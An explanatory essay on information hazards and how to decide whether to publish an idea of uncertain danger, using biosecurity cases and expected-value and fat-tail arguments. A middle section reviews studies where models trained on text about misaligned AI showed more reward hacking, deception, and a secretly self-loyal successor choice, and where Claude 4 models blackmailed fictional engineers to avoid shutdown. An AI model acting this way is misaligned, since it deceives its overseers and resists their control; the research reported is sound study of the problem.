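# Deciding what to do with a possibly dangerous idea when its severity cannot be assessed

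## The problem and the rule proposed for it

An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in *Information Hazards* (2011), and it has since caught on, often shortened to "infohazard", among people who work on biosecurity and AI safety. Anyone who comes upon such information has to choose between publishing it, showing it to a few people and keeping it quiet. The choice is hardest for someone who suspects that an idea could do harm but cannot tell whether the harm would be slight or disastrous. One answer is to assign the disastrous outcome a small probability and base the decision on it, which usually means saying nothing.

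Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, describe a case from 2013 in which a team of microbiologists believed they had found a new type of botulinum toxin, the nerve poison that causes botulism. They found that its genetic sequence differed substantially from those of the seven known types, and that the antitoxins for those types did not neutralise it. Publishing the sequence might have made the toxin easier for a poisoner to obtain when no treatment existed, or the sequence might have been useless to anyone without a good laboratory and a lot of skill. The team asked to publish without depositing the sequence in a public database, and the journal agreed. Other laboratories later obtained strains of the bacterium, and their tests contradicted the original findings on both the sequence and the antitoxins. The danger was probably much smaller than it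 had seemed, but the researchers had to decide before anyone knew this. The secrecy may also have delayed this discovery because, as Lewis and colleagues point out, it left fewer groups able to work on the toxin.

### What counts as an information hazard

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes lies and errors, however much damage they do. "Risk" is the most important word for the decision. *What are information hazards?*, by the research group Convergence Analysis, explains that publishing a paper about a technology that looks dangerous can pose an information hazard even if the technology later proves harmless. Information can also be hazardous without doing more harm than good overall, so a result can carry a real risk and still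 be worth publishing.

Convergence Analysis also advises against applying the label to all of biology. When nobody has a specific reason to expect harm, the group would use only the term "potential information hazard". An idea is a suspected hazard only if somebody has some reason to think it is dangerous but doesn't know how dangerous.

Three of the more than thirty entries in Bostrom's catalogue bear directly on how much withholding information can help. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A researcher can often publish the finding and hold back the data, as the botulinum team did. With an idea hazard, the general idea is dangerous even without the details, so leaving out the technical appendix does not help much. The thought of using nuclear fission in a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, and every rival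 learns from a successful test that the effort can succeed.

An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a powerful idea, even one already in print. A person bent on doing harm has many methods to choose from, and a public warning narrows the search. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to an associate about a book he had been reading on chemical and biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center (2010), a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, quotes the message, in which he said his side had become aware of the weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly voicing concern that people could make them from easily available materials. The two men started a weapons programme the following month, on a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Trying to hide an idea can also draw attention to it, because, as Bostrom notes,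 an adversary who sees the attempt may infer that the idea is worth having.

In all these examples one person uses information against others, but some information harms the person who learns it. Bostrom's cases range from the spoiled ending of a film to a cartoon broadcast in Japan in 1997, whose flashing images sent 685 children to hospital. Some readers feared that they could also be harmed by learning about Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI. The web forum LessWrong banned discussion of it for years. The difference matters because a warning lets people avoid a spoiler they would rather not hear, but it doesn't protect them from a recipe for making nuclear weapons cheaply from household materials, the example in the post *Don't use 'infohazard' for collectively destructive info*. The average hearer might well profit from knowing the recipe, while society as a whole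 would rather that nobody knew it. The post proposes keeping "infohazard" for information that the hearer would rather avoid and calling the other sort an "exfohazard", whereas Bostrom's wider sense covers both.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Someone who says "I don't know how bad this could be" may mean any of three things, and the case for silence differs for each.

The person may know what the harm would look like but have no idea how likely it is. Smallpox kills about 30 per cent of the people it infects, and its genome is public, but nobody can put a firm figure on the chance that someone will rebuild the virus from the published sequence and release it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out the terms decision theorists use for this. A decision-maker faces "risk" when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and "uncertainty" when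 they know the outcomes but the probabilities are missing or too vague to use. The distinction goes back to the economist Frank Knight in 1921. In *Nature* in 2010, the science policy specialist Andy Stirling complained that expert advisers habitually ignore it and present uncertainty as measurable risk. He pointed to 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy technologies. Many gave tiny error ranges or none, yet their results differed by orders of magnitude, enough to support almost any ranking of the technologies. Energy is among the best-studied fields for comparisons of this kind, so a lone researcher's figure for the danger of a new idea is unlikely to be more reliable.

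Ignorance of severity can involve more than missing probabilities. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) uses the term "great uncertainty" for cases where people lack more than the probabilities, for instance when they do not know what the consequences of an option could be. The paper is about nanotechnology, whose critics worried about self-replicating machines that nobody knew to be feasible. If a researcher can list the possible levels of harm (nothing, a few poisonings, an epidemic), only the probability of each level is missing. If the list is incomplete, the researcher cannot assign probabilities to the levels that were left out.

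Severity can also stay unknown because people are careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists information hazards among the reasons the size of AI-related biological and chemical risks remains so uncertain. The direct way to measure the danger is to compare how well people do weapons-related work with and without an AI system. Running or publishing such a study might breach national security law or the weapons conventions, so researchers often test people on harmless substitute tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Much of the other relevant data is classified.

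The remaining kind of ignorance is about whether releasing the idea would, on balance, do good or harm. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations published an unexpected result. They had added a gene that affects the immune system to mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. If the same change worked in smallpox, it might make the human vaccine ineffective. Some experts thought that the paper could only endanger people and should never have appeared. Others thought it was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox. The two sides largely agreed about what could go wrong but disagreed about whether publication did more good or harm.

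In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes a harmless form of this predicament from a serious one. Helping an old lady across the road might, through a chain of accidents, lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century. But leaving her on the kerb might do the same, and there is no more reason to believe one story than the other, so the two cancel out when one weighs up what to expect. The serious form arises when there are real reasons to think that an act would tend to have much better consequences than the alternative, real reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Her example is a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Saving children's lives also changes the size of the population, an effect "of unknown net valence" that may be larger than the direct benefit. The mousepox case has the same structure, because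 the arguments about arming a terrorist and those about preparing a defence are not symmetrical and so do not cancel out. This is a problem for any rule of keeping quiet when in doubt, since people may also doubt whether keeping quiet is safer.

### The worst-case rule

The main support for the rule is the idea of expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a train has an even chance of running ten minutes late and a one-in-ten chance of running an hour late, and otherwise arrives on time. The expected delay is 0.5 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 11 minutes, and more than half of it comes from the unlikely hour-long delay. The unlikely, extreme end of a range of outcomes is called its tail. *Three conceptions of risk* gives the standard account of risk as probability times severity. On this account,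 a bad enough tail can outweigh all the other outcomes. Bostrom accepts this for threats to human survival, which he writes can deserve substantial concern even if they are very unlikely and very remote, because so much is at stake.

Lewis and colleagues apply similar reasoning to dangerous findings in biology. Uncertainty about the degree of hazard, in their words, is "usually a cause for caution rather than reassurance", because underestimating a hazard has worse consequences than overestimating it. They add that information which clarifies the hazard is therefore very valuable. Drop the "usually", read "caution" as silence, and the result is the worst-case rule. Laid out as an argument it runs:

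1. Someone has reason to suspect that an idea is an information hazard.
2. That person cannot assess how severe the harm would be.
3. Catastrophe therefore has a probability above zero.
4. A catastrophe would be a vast loss, and nobody could undo it.
5. Withholding the idea costs little.
6. So the person should withhold the idea.

The argument has a gap. Someone could accept all five premises and still publish, on the ground that the probability of catastrophe, though above zero, is so tiny that even a small loss from withholding the idea outweighs the risk. The argument needs a reason why a probability above zero should be decisive. A calculation could supply one if the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds the loss from withholding. So could a decision rule that bases the choice on the worst outcome, whatever its probability, as some versions of the precautionary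 principle do. The calculation needs at least a rough probability of catastrophe, which a person in the position that premise 2 describes may not have. The decision rule needs no probability, but it needs some other way to exclude far-fetched fears.

Hansson shows why that filter matters. He uses the term "mere possibility argument" for the claim that nobody should take an action because it could lead to something terrible. Such arguments are sometimes good. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol and puts it to his head for fun, he should listen to a bystander who says it might be loaded, even with no reason to think it is, because he loses nothing by putting it down. The same kind of argument is weaker as a reason to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to the right organ. The devices might prove toxic after many years of use, which is no less possible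 than the pistol being loaded, but they might also cure diseases better than present treatments do. Hansson adds that people can produce such warnings without limit, since almost any action might start a quarrel that ends in a war. He would set a warning aside unless there is reason to find it more credible for the action in question than for the alternatives.

The worst-case rule therefore depends heavily on premises 1 and 5, which are the easiest to overlook. If the suspicion has no specific basis, the rule would silence nearly everyone. If withholding the idea has significant drawbacks, the case is more like the drug carriers than the pistol.

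Someone facing a real decision can test the argument piece by piece. Checking whether the severity really cannot be assessed tests premises 1 and 2, because the suspicion may prove unfounded or the harm may turn out to have an upper limit. Premises 3 and 4 can be tested by calculating how far above zero the probability would have to be, given the size of the loss, for the argument to hold. Counting the risks of silence tests premise 5. The choice of decision rule affects whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Taking advice is another test of premise 2, since a colleague may be able to judge what the first person could not. The conclusion also treats withholding as the only alternative to publishing, but a researcher might instead release part of the idea, release it later, or show it only to people who can build a defence.

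Bostrom does not reach the rule's conclusion in general, and writes that "in many cases, the best response is no response", meaning carrying on as though the hazard did not exist. The benefits of information may be so large that people invest too little in finding and spreading it, even after allowing for the hazards. Ignorance is also dangerous, often more so than knowledge. Where a response is necessary, he considers options other than secrecy, such as putting less effort into looking for certain kinds of information, or telling people more when the danger comes from partial knowledge. He also warns that policies to restrict information have often served special interests.

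These remarks are a weaker objection to the worst-case rule than they may seem, because they cover the whole catalogue, including embarrassments and film endings, while the rule concerns only ideas that might be catastrophic. Bostrom leaves open what policy to adopt for those ideas. He sees a case for asking which fields of knowledge people should support and which they should perhaps impede, and for including outsiders in that discussion because scholars tend to favour their own subjects. He also sees a case for unlimited freedom of inquiry. He observes that perhaps the strongest reason for it would itself be an information hazard, because convenient exceptions could weaken the norm of telling the truth.

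## Checking whether the severity really cannot be assessed

People often say that they cannot assess a danger when they have not yet tried. An afternoon's work may show that the idea is harmless, that it was published years ago, or that somebody could test it, as other laboratories did in the botulinum case.

The easiest check is to write a sentence or two saying who would use the idea, what they would do with it and who would get hurt. If this can't be done, there is no specific reason for suspicion and the worst-case rule does not apply. If it can, the next questions are how large the effect could be, how many other people have the idea, and whether anyone can safely measure the danger.

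### Potency and rarity

Convergence Analysis offers a heuristic based on the size of an idea's effect and the number of people who have the idea. It is meant to quickly identify the few pieces of information that deserve longer thought, since worrying about every piece would paralyse a researcher. The researcher first sets aside anything unrelated to advanced technology or catastrophic risk, then asks how potent the remaining information is. Potency depends on how many people the information could affect, how strongly and for how long. The knowledge that nuclear weapons are possible is very potent, unlike the knowledge of what someone ate for breakfast. If the potency is low, the researcher can go ahead.

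Potency is easier to judge than severity because it doesn't require estimating a probability or deciding whether the effect would be good or bad. It also sets an upper limit on the harm. Someone who finds a flaw in a city's bus ticket machines may not know how many people would exploit it, but the bus company cannot lose more than its fares. This limit is only as reliable as the list of possible outcomes used to set it, so it is of little use to someone who doesn't know what a new technology could do.

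If the potency is high, the person considers counterfactual rarity, which is how unlikely it is that others already have the information or will have it soon. An idea is rarer if it takes specialised knowledge to reach, is counterintuitive, or is something few people have much incentive to look for. Everyone now knows that nuclear weapons are possible, so Convergence Analysis sees no point in hiding the fact and would work on controlling nuclear materials instead. The group advises thinking hard about the hazard, and perhaps limiting who learns of it, only when potency and rarity are both high, as with a new way to engineer a virus.

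Searching is the obvious way to check how rare an idea is. In 1979 the US Department of Energy went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing Howard Morland's article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government's case weakened when it emerged that some of the supposedly secret information had appeared in a students' encyclopedia a few years before.

A search can also mislead, because an idea that is common in one group may be rare among the people who might misuse it. Convergence Analysis gives the example of someone who reads about a technology in academic journals and then warns national security officials, who would never have read them. The warning could make a government more likely to turn the technology into a weapon.

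### What an amateur's idea can add

People who favour open discussion of catastrophic risks argue that an amateur's alarming idea is usually less original than it seems. If someone with no training in a field thought of it in a day, specialists have probably already considered it and dismissed it as trivial or unthreatening. Someone working only from Wikipedia is unlikely to find a powerful method that a determined adversary, such as a rogue state's secret service, could not have found already. An idea also adds little if it closely resembles something public, such as a genome similar to that of a pandemic flu virus already in print. The argument does not cover people with unusual access, such as a scientist with unpublished results.

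Critics reply that a secret service is the wrong comparison. Most criminals and terrorists are not masterminds, and they may miss an idea that a bright amateur finds easily, yet pick it up as soon as somebody posts it. An idea hazard is also within an amateur's reach, since it needs no technical detail. The critics seem to be right. Al-Zawahiri, for example, needed only a hint about where to look. The fact that the amateur needed only a day of thought is good evidence that the idea adds nothing to a state weapons programme, but much weaker evidence that it adds nothing for a poisoner with a few thousand dollars.

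### Why low rarity does not settle the choice

People often treat low rarity as permission to publish. Suppose that publishing would do harm *H* and benefit *B* if nobody else ever had the idea, and that there is a probability *q* that someone else is about to publish it anyway. The author's choice makes a difference only in the remaining cases. The expected harm from publishing is therefore (1 − *q*)*H*, the expected benefit is (1 − *q*)*B*, and the net effect is

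(1 − *q*)(*B* − *H*).

Unless *q* is exactly 1, this has the same sign as *B* − *H*. If the harm is 100, the benefit is 60 and there is a 90 per cent chance that someone else will publish, publishing adds 10 units of harm and 6 of benefit. Publishing is still a mistake, though a smaller one than if no one else would have published. Convergence Analysis applies its heuristic to beneficial information in the same way. Where everyone already knows that washing hands prevents disease, repeating the advice does little good, and supplying clean water does more.

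If other people already know an idea or are likely to find it, that is a reason to spend less time agonising over whether to publish it and more time on defences. It can change the decision only if it reduces the harm and the benefit of publishing by different amounts. Publishing a flaw together with its remedy keeps some of its benefit, because the next person to find the flaw may leave the remedy out. When a famous author repeats a known idea, much of the harm may remain, since the repetition may draw attention to the idea while adding hardly any knowledge.

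### A scale for results in AI research

Some researchers who try to make AI safer worry that their results could also help someone build a dangerously powerful system. They have discussed a rough scale for judging this, which starts from a list of the ingredients that such a system still lacks. A result gets a rating on:

- **progress**, from relevant but clearly insufficient, through possibly sufficient, to plausibly a full solution for one of the ingredients;
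- **concreteness**, from an abstract idea, through an impractical method, to a practical one;
- **surprise**, from a synthesis of ideas in the field, through an improvement on one of them and an idea brought in from another field, to something completely out of the blue.

Progress and concreteness correspond to potency, and surprise to rarity. An unexpected, practical method that may complete a missing ingredient calls for the most caution, while a survey of known ideas needs hardly any. The scale has two weaknesses. A good list of missing ingredients would help anyone racing to build the system, so researchers might have to keep it private, where outsiders could not debate it. A very surprising result may also show that the list was wrong, so the scale is least reliable for the results it rates as most dangerous.

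### A suspected hazard that researchers measured

Since 2025 several teams have tested whether training on text about misaligned AI can make a language model misaligned. Misaligned systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, for example by deceiving people or resisting shutdown. A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet, in a stage called pretraining. Its developers then turn it into a useful assistant in post-training. The pretraining text includes novels, news and technical papers about misaligned AI, and a model that learns from them how AIs behave might behave that way itself. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so it excludes novels, but an accurate paper on how AI systems deceive people could qualify.

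*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Hu, Wright and colleagues, January 2025) reports an early test at the AI company Anthropic. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose, as when a model rewrites the tests meant to check its code. The team generated two sets of fictional documents about Claude, Anthropic's model, one in which Claude cheated whenever it could and one in which it never did. The documents discussed cheating but contained no examples of it. The team trained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that invited cheating, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with reported faults. The largest model cheated in 4.7 per cent of cases before this training. The rate rose to 9.1 per cent after training on the documents about a cheating Claude and fell to 3.5 per cent after training on the documents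 in which Claude never cheated.

Realistic post-training removed most of the damage. It brought the already rare attempts to rewrite the tests back to about zero. It also removed the increase in deception, except under one training method, where deceptive reasoning stayed at 1.5 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent without the documents. Slight increases in milder cheating remained, though some may be noise. The exposure was also unrealistic, because the models were trained on about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about Claude's cheating in one block at the end of pretraining, whereas real texts on the subject are scattered across the web. Hu and colleagues concluded that the results gave no immediate cause for concern about the models of the time.

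A week later, *Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, came close to the worst-case rule. It warned that publishing descriptions of how AI could do harm may make AI systems more likely to do it. In March 2025 Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who posts as TurnTrout (2025), brought the worry to a wider audience in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* and asked for experiments. When a commenter urged him to add that people should still write about the dangers, he answered that this was "an empirical question", since public discussion would do harm if the effect was strong and developers did nothing about it. He then added a note that pessimists should not stop sharing their opinions, and that their silence would hardly matter among trillions of other tokens. Turner has also called the effect "pretty hypothetical",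 according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the most thorough experiment so far. The team trained models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the material about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, they added invented documents, about 1 per cent of the training text, in which AIs faced a temptation. The AIs gave in to it in one model's documents and resisted it in the other's. The models then answered thousands of two-option questions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The team wrote documents to match some of the questions but not others, which came from a textbook on AI safety, to test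 whether the effect would spread. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents on misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

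The drop from 45 to 31 per cent came from filtering out nearly all talk of AI, around 9 per cent of the pretraining data, so it doesn't show how much warnings about AI risk contributed. Adding documents about misbehaving AI is a more direct test, and it raised the rate by six points on the matching questions and not at all on the others. Those documents came to 5 billion tokens in pretraining alone, as much text as a million essays of nearly 4,000 words each, so one more essay would have an effect far too small to detect.

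Post-training narrowed the gaps without closing them. When the team also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, though they also found that introducing such documents late in training could do lasting damage. Their models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and could not do the long, independent tasks on which serious misconduct would matter most. The team could afford only one training run for each version.

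OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tests the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 documents about misbehaving AIs and another on as many about well-behaved ones, and gave a third neither set. All three then went through training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training that might have hidden a difference. On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the copies ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps between them. On more realistic tests, including conversations and tasks where the model acts on its own, the copies trained on the two sets of documents did not differ consistently. In conversation, both did at least as well as the third copy. OpenAI tentatively suggests that any text about the problem makes it more salient to the model, which then learns good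 conduct more easily.

Anthropic found more support for the original worry. In tests, its Claude 4 models had blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this largely to gaps in safety training. They think that where this training gave no guidance, the model fell back on expectations about AI from pretraining, which it probably got from science fiction. Training on stories about admirable AIs, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. This shows that good stories help, but it doesn't establish that the blackmail was caused by bad ones. Ars Technica (2026), in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, describes a less careful public account, in which Anthropic says the behaviour came primarily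 from internet text that portrays AI as evil.

Later work makes it less likely that silence about AI risk would help. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In 100 of them, a helpful person started giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The model then did the same in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. If a model can pick up bad habits from stories about people, hiding the ones about AI would leave most of the text that could teach those habits. The form of the text also seems to matter. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) examines models that become broadly misaligned after narrow extra training. AI-written text could produce this effect, but human-written web text did not, except by making the models incoherent. That is mildly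 reassuring for human authors, though it concerns training after pretraining, and the bad character may already have formed by then.

For someone deciding whether to publish an essay on AI risk, these results are much better than a guess. Any harm one essay does through training data is tiny, while its benefit comes through human readers and does not shrink because the internet is large. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027* about a takeover by misaligned AI, makes this argument in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* and adds that if the effect proves important, developers can clean their data or add stories about well-behaved AIs. Tice and colleagues found adding such stories far more effective than filtering. The ideas in such essays may also be too easy to work out for withholding them to help. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*,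 on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that an AI clever enough to be dangerous could work out for itself that resources are useful and that being switched off would stop it reaching its goals.

### Hazards that nobody can safely test

Researchers could run the experiments on AI texts because they could build a model, feed it the suspect material, measure the result and throw the model away. Tice and colleagues even released their documents about misbehaving AIs, which allowed OpenAI to repeat the test.

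Some hazards cannot be fully tested without doing the harmful thing itself. Nobody can be certain whether the mousepox change would let smallpox defeat its vaccine without making that virus. The only sure way to find out whether a public warning will give terrorists an idea is to issue it, and, as Convergence Analysis notes, nobody can "un-share" information afterwards. Tests on harmless substitutes help, but only to the extent that the substitutes resemble the actual hazard.

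The severity of other hazards depends on unknown adversaries. Researchers can measure how much a set of instructions helps a volunteer in a laboratory, but not how many people want to use the instructions, what those people already know or which obstacle is holding them back. A trial with chemistry students in 1998 might have shown how hard it was to make a crude poison, but not that al-Qaeda's leaders had yet to take an interest.

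The danger may also depend on technology that does not exist yet. Hu and colleagues warn that more capable models might learn from ordinary web text what their own models learned only from concentrated training data. They also found a sign that post-training can hide an effect without removing it. After one form of post-training, all their models showed very little interest in reward. But after further training that rewarded cheating, the models that had been trained on text about a cheating Claude began to reason about maximising reward much more often than the others. Experiments like these can only test models that exist at the time, but the text stays online and later models can learn from it.

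## Calculating with a small probability of catastrophe

When nobody can test a hazard, nobody can give an accurate probability of catastrophe. But to decide what to do, it may be enough to know whether the probability is above or below a threshold, and that threshold is easy to calculate.

Suppose that publishing an idea would bring 100 units of good, and that a catastrophe would cost 1,000,000 of the same units. Let *p* be the amount by which publishing raises the probability of the catastrophe. Compared with silence, the expected value of publishing is

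100 − *p* × 1,000,000.

Publishing breaks even when *p* is 1 in 10,000. In general, the break-even probability is the benefit divided by the loss. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 1,000, ten times the benefit, so the person should withhold the idea. If *p* is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is only 10, so they should publish.

The worst-case rule assumes that catastrophe has a probability above zero. In this example, silence is the better choice only if the probability is above 1 in 10,000, which is a much stronger premise and needs its own support. A person who knows very little about the probability can still decide, because the choice is hard only when the range of possible values includes that threshold. Someone who can say only that the probability lies between one in a billion and 1 in 50,000 should publish, even though the top of that range is 20,000 times the bottom.

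The break-even probability of catastrophe rises with the idea's benefit. It is 1 in 100 for an idea that would bring 10,000 units of good, perhaps because it points to a vaccine, and 1 in a million for a curiosity worth 1 unit. The chance that somebody else will publish usually leaves this threshold unchanged, because it reduces the expected benefit and harm by the same proportion. The calculation omits the catastrophes that withholding an idea can lead to.

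### When the size of the loss is unknown

The loss of 1,000,000 was an assumption, and nobody knows how large the loss from a suspected hazard would be. Suppose the person lists seven possible severities from 1 to 1,000,000, each ten times the last, and gives them equal probability because there is no reason to favour one. The median severity is 1,000, but expected value depends on the mean, which is 1,111,111 ÷ 7, or about 159,000. The highest severity accounts for 90 per cent of that mean.

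Then the person wonders whether a million is the limit and extends the list to a billion. The list now has ten equally likely severities with a mean of about 111 million, which is 700 times the earlier mean, although the person has learned nothing about the idea. If the chance that publishing does any harm is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss rises from 16 to about 11,000. With a benefit of 100, the person should publish if the list ends at a million but not if it ends at a billion, so the answer depends on the assumed upper limit.

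The equal probabilities matter as much as the limit. On the short list, they give the worst outcome a 1 in 7 chance if there is any harm at all. Although equal probabilities look like an admission of ignorance, this is a strong assumption, because for many kinds of harm, such as earthquakes, big events are much rarer than small ones. The table shows how the mean changes if each tenfold step up in severity is also less probable than the one before.

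| Probability at each tenfold step in severity | Mean, list up to a million | Mean, list up to a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 159,000 | 111 million |
| Falls tenfold | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| Falls a hundredfold | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In the bottom row, the probability falls faster than the severity rises, so the tail hardly affects the mean. In the middle row, the probability falls as fast as the severity rises, so the mean grows slowly with each outcome added to the list. Someone who cannot tell which row describes their idea will find it very hard to estimate the mean, which ranges from about 1 to 111 million across the rows.

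### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Weitzman (2009) argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that ignorance itself makes the tail of a probability distribution fatter. He calls a tail "fat" if the probability of ever more extreme outcomes approaches zero more slowly than exponentially. People learn about probabilities from experience, which contains few extreme events or none, so the data leave some doubt about how widely the outcomes can spread. Averaging over that doubt, as a careful statistician should, gives a fatter tail than any single estimate of the spread would.

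An extra unit of income is worth more to people who have almost nothing, and in the formulas economists commonly use, its worth rises without limit as income approaches zero. When analysts multiply that worth by a probability with a fat tail and add up the results, the total can be infinite. This is the core of Weitzman's "dismal theorem". Analysts can get a finite answer only by imposing a limit on how bad a catastrophe can be. Weitzman does this with a figure modelled on the value economists place on saving one statistical life, but applied to the end of civilisation or of the natural world. The answer then depends heavily on that figure, much as it depended on the top of the list in the example.

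With thin tails, an analyst can ignore everything beyond a certain point and know that little has been lost, but Weitzman argued that fat tails have no such point. To show that this might matter in practice, he used 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, which the UN's climate panel had cited in 2007. After allowing for the greenhouse gases that warming would release from soils and permafrost, he estimated a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C of warming within two centuries or so, and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C. He described these figures as "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

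The economist William Nordhaus accepted that tails can matter enormously but doubted that they often matter this much. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, suggests testing whether the best decision keeps changing as rarer and more extreme outcomes are included. For example, a town might forbid building within 100 metres of a geological fault after considering only earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance of happening each year. It then considers rarer and stronger ones. If the safe distance soon stops changing, the town can use that distance. If it rises to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000 and never stops, no best policy exists, and this is the only case the dismal theorem describes.

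A fat tail is not enough to produce it. In Nordhaus's simplified version, the value people get from a level of consumption *c* is *c*^(1−α)/(1−α), where α is greater than 1 and measures how strongly they dislike risk. Near zero, the probability density of *c* is proportional to *c*^*k*, and a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite only if

2 + *k* − α > 0.

With α = 2.5 and *k* = 1.5, the left-hand side is 1 and the loss is finite. With α = 3.5 and *k* = 1, it is −0.5 and the loss is infinite. The tail is fat in both cases, so a fat tail alone does not make the loss infinite. The bottom row of the table is another example, since it would have a fat tail if it continued forever, but its mean would still be 1.1.

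Nordhaus also objects to the infinite aversion to ruin. A society with such an aversion would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 10^−1,000,000. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when removing them costs too much, so he would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. For climate change, he thinks evidence from the distant past puts an upper bound on warming, though a fairly high one, and that the record of economic collapses does not show a fat enough tail. He concludes that "no loaded gun of strong tail dominance has been uncovered to date".

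His most useful observation for someone with a dangerous idea is that Weitzman's theorem describes how bad the future might be but includes no policies. A decision depends on how much an action would change that future. If no available measure could stop the very largest asteroids, they are irrelevant to the choice between measures, however terrible they would be. Similarly, *p* in the example is the difference that publishing makes to the chance of catastrophe. A person may be right that some new technology could cause human extinction and still have little reason to keep quiet about it, if silence wouldn't lower the chance of extinction.

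Weitzman seems right that data alone will not determine an upper limit on the harm, and Nordhaus seems right that refusing to set one leads to absurd spending. Sometimes the limit is clear from the subject, as with the bus ticket machines. For an engineered pandemic, the limit is at least the death of everyone alive, and people who also count the generations that would never be born will set it far higher. They can therefore agree with others on every fact about the virus and still use a much lower break-even probability.

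### Why the probability should not be zero

A person might hope to escape all this by proving that the idea is harmless. If the probability of catastrophe is zero, its size no longer matters. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why a proof of safety cannot bring the probability down that far. When experts calculate the chance of a disaster, they are really giving the chance of the disaster if their argument is sound, and it might not be. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the argument for safety is sound. Then

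P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

The first term covers cases where the argument is sound, and the second covers cases where it contains a serious mistake. Suppose experts put the risk at one in a billion, their argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is 1 in 100,000. The total is about 1 in 100,000, roughly ten thousand times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that their argument is flawed. The second term remains even if the experts argue that a disaster is impossible, because that argument could also be flawed. In their example, Ord and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for both the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one, which gives about one in a million.

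Serious mistakes are common enough to matter in these calculations. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors. High stakes do not prevent such errors. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and killed a Japanese fisherman.

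Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions without destroying the stars, and from this they calculated a risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. The calculation took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

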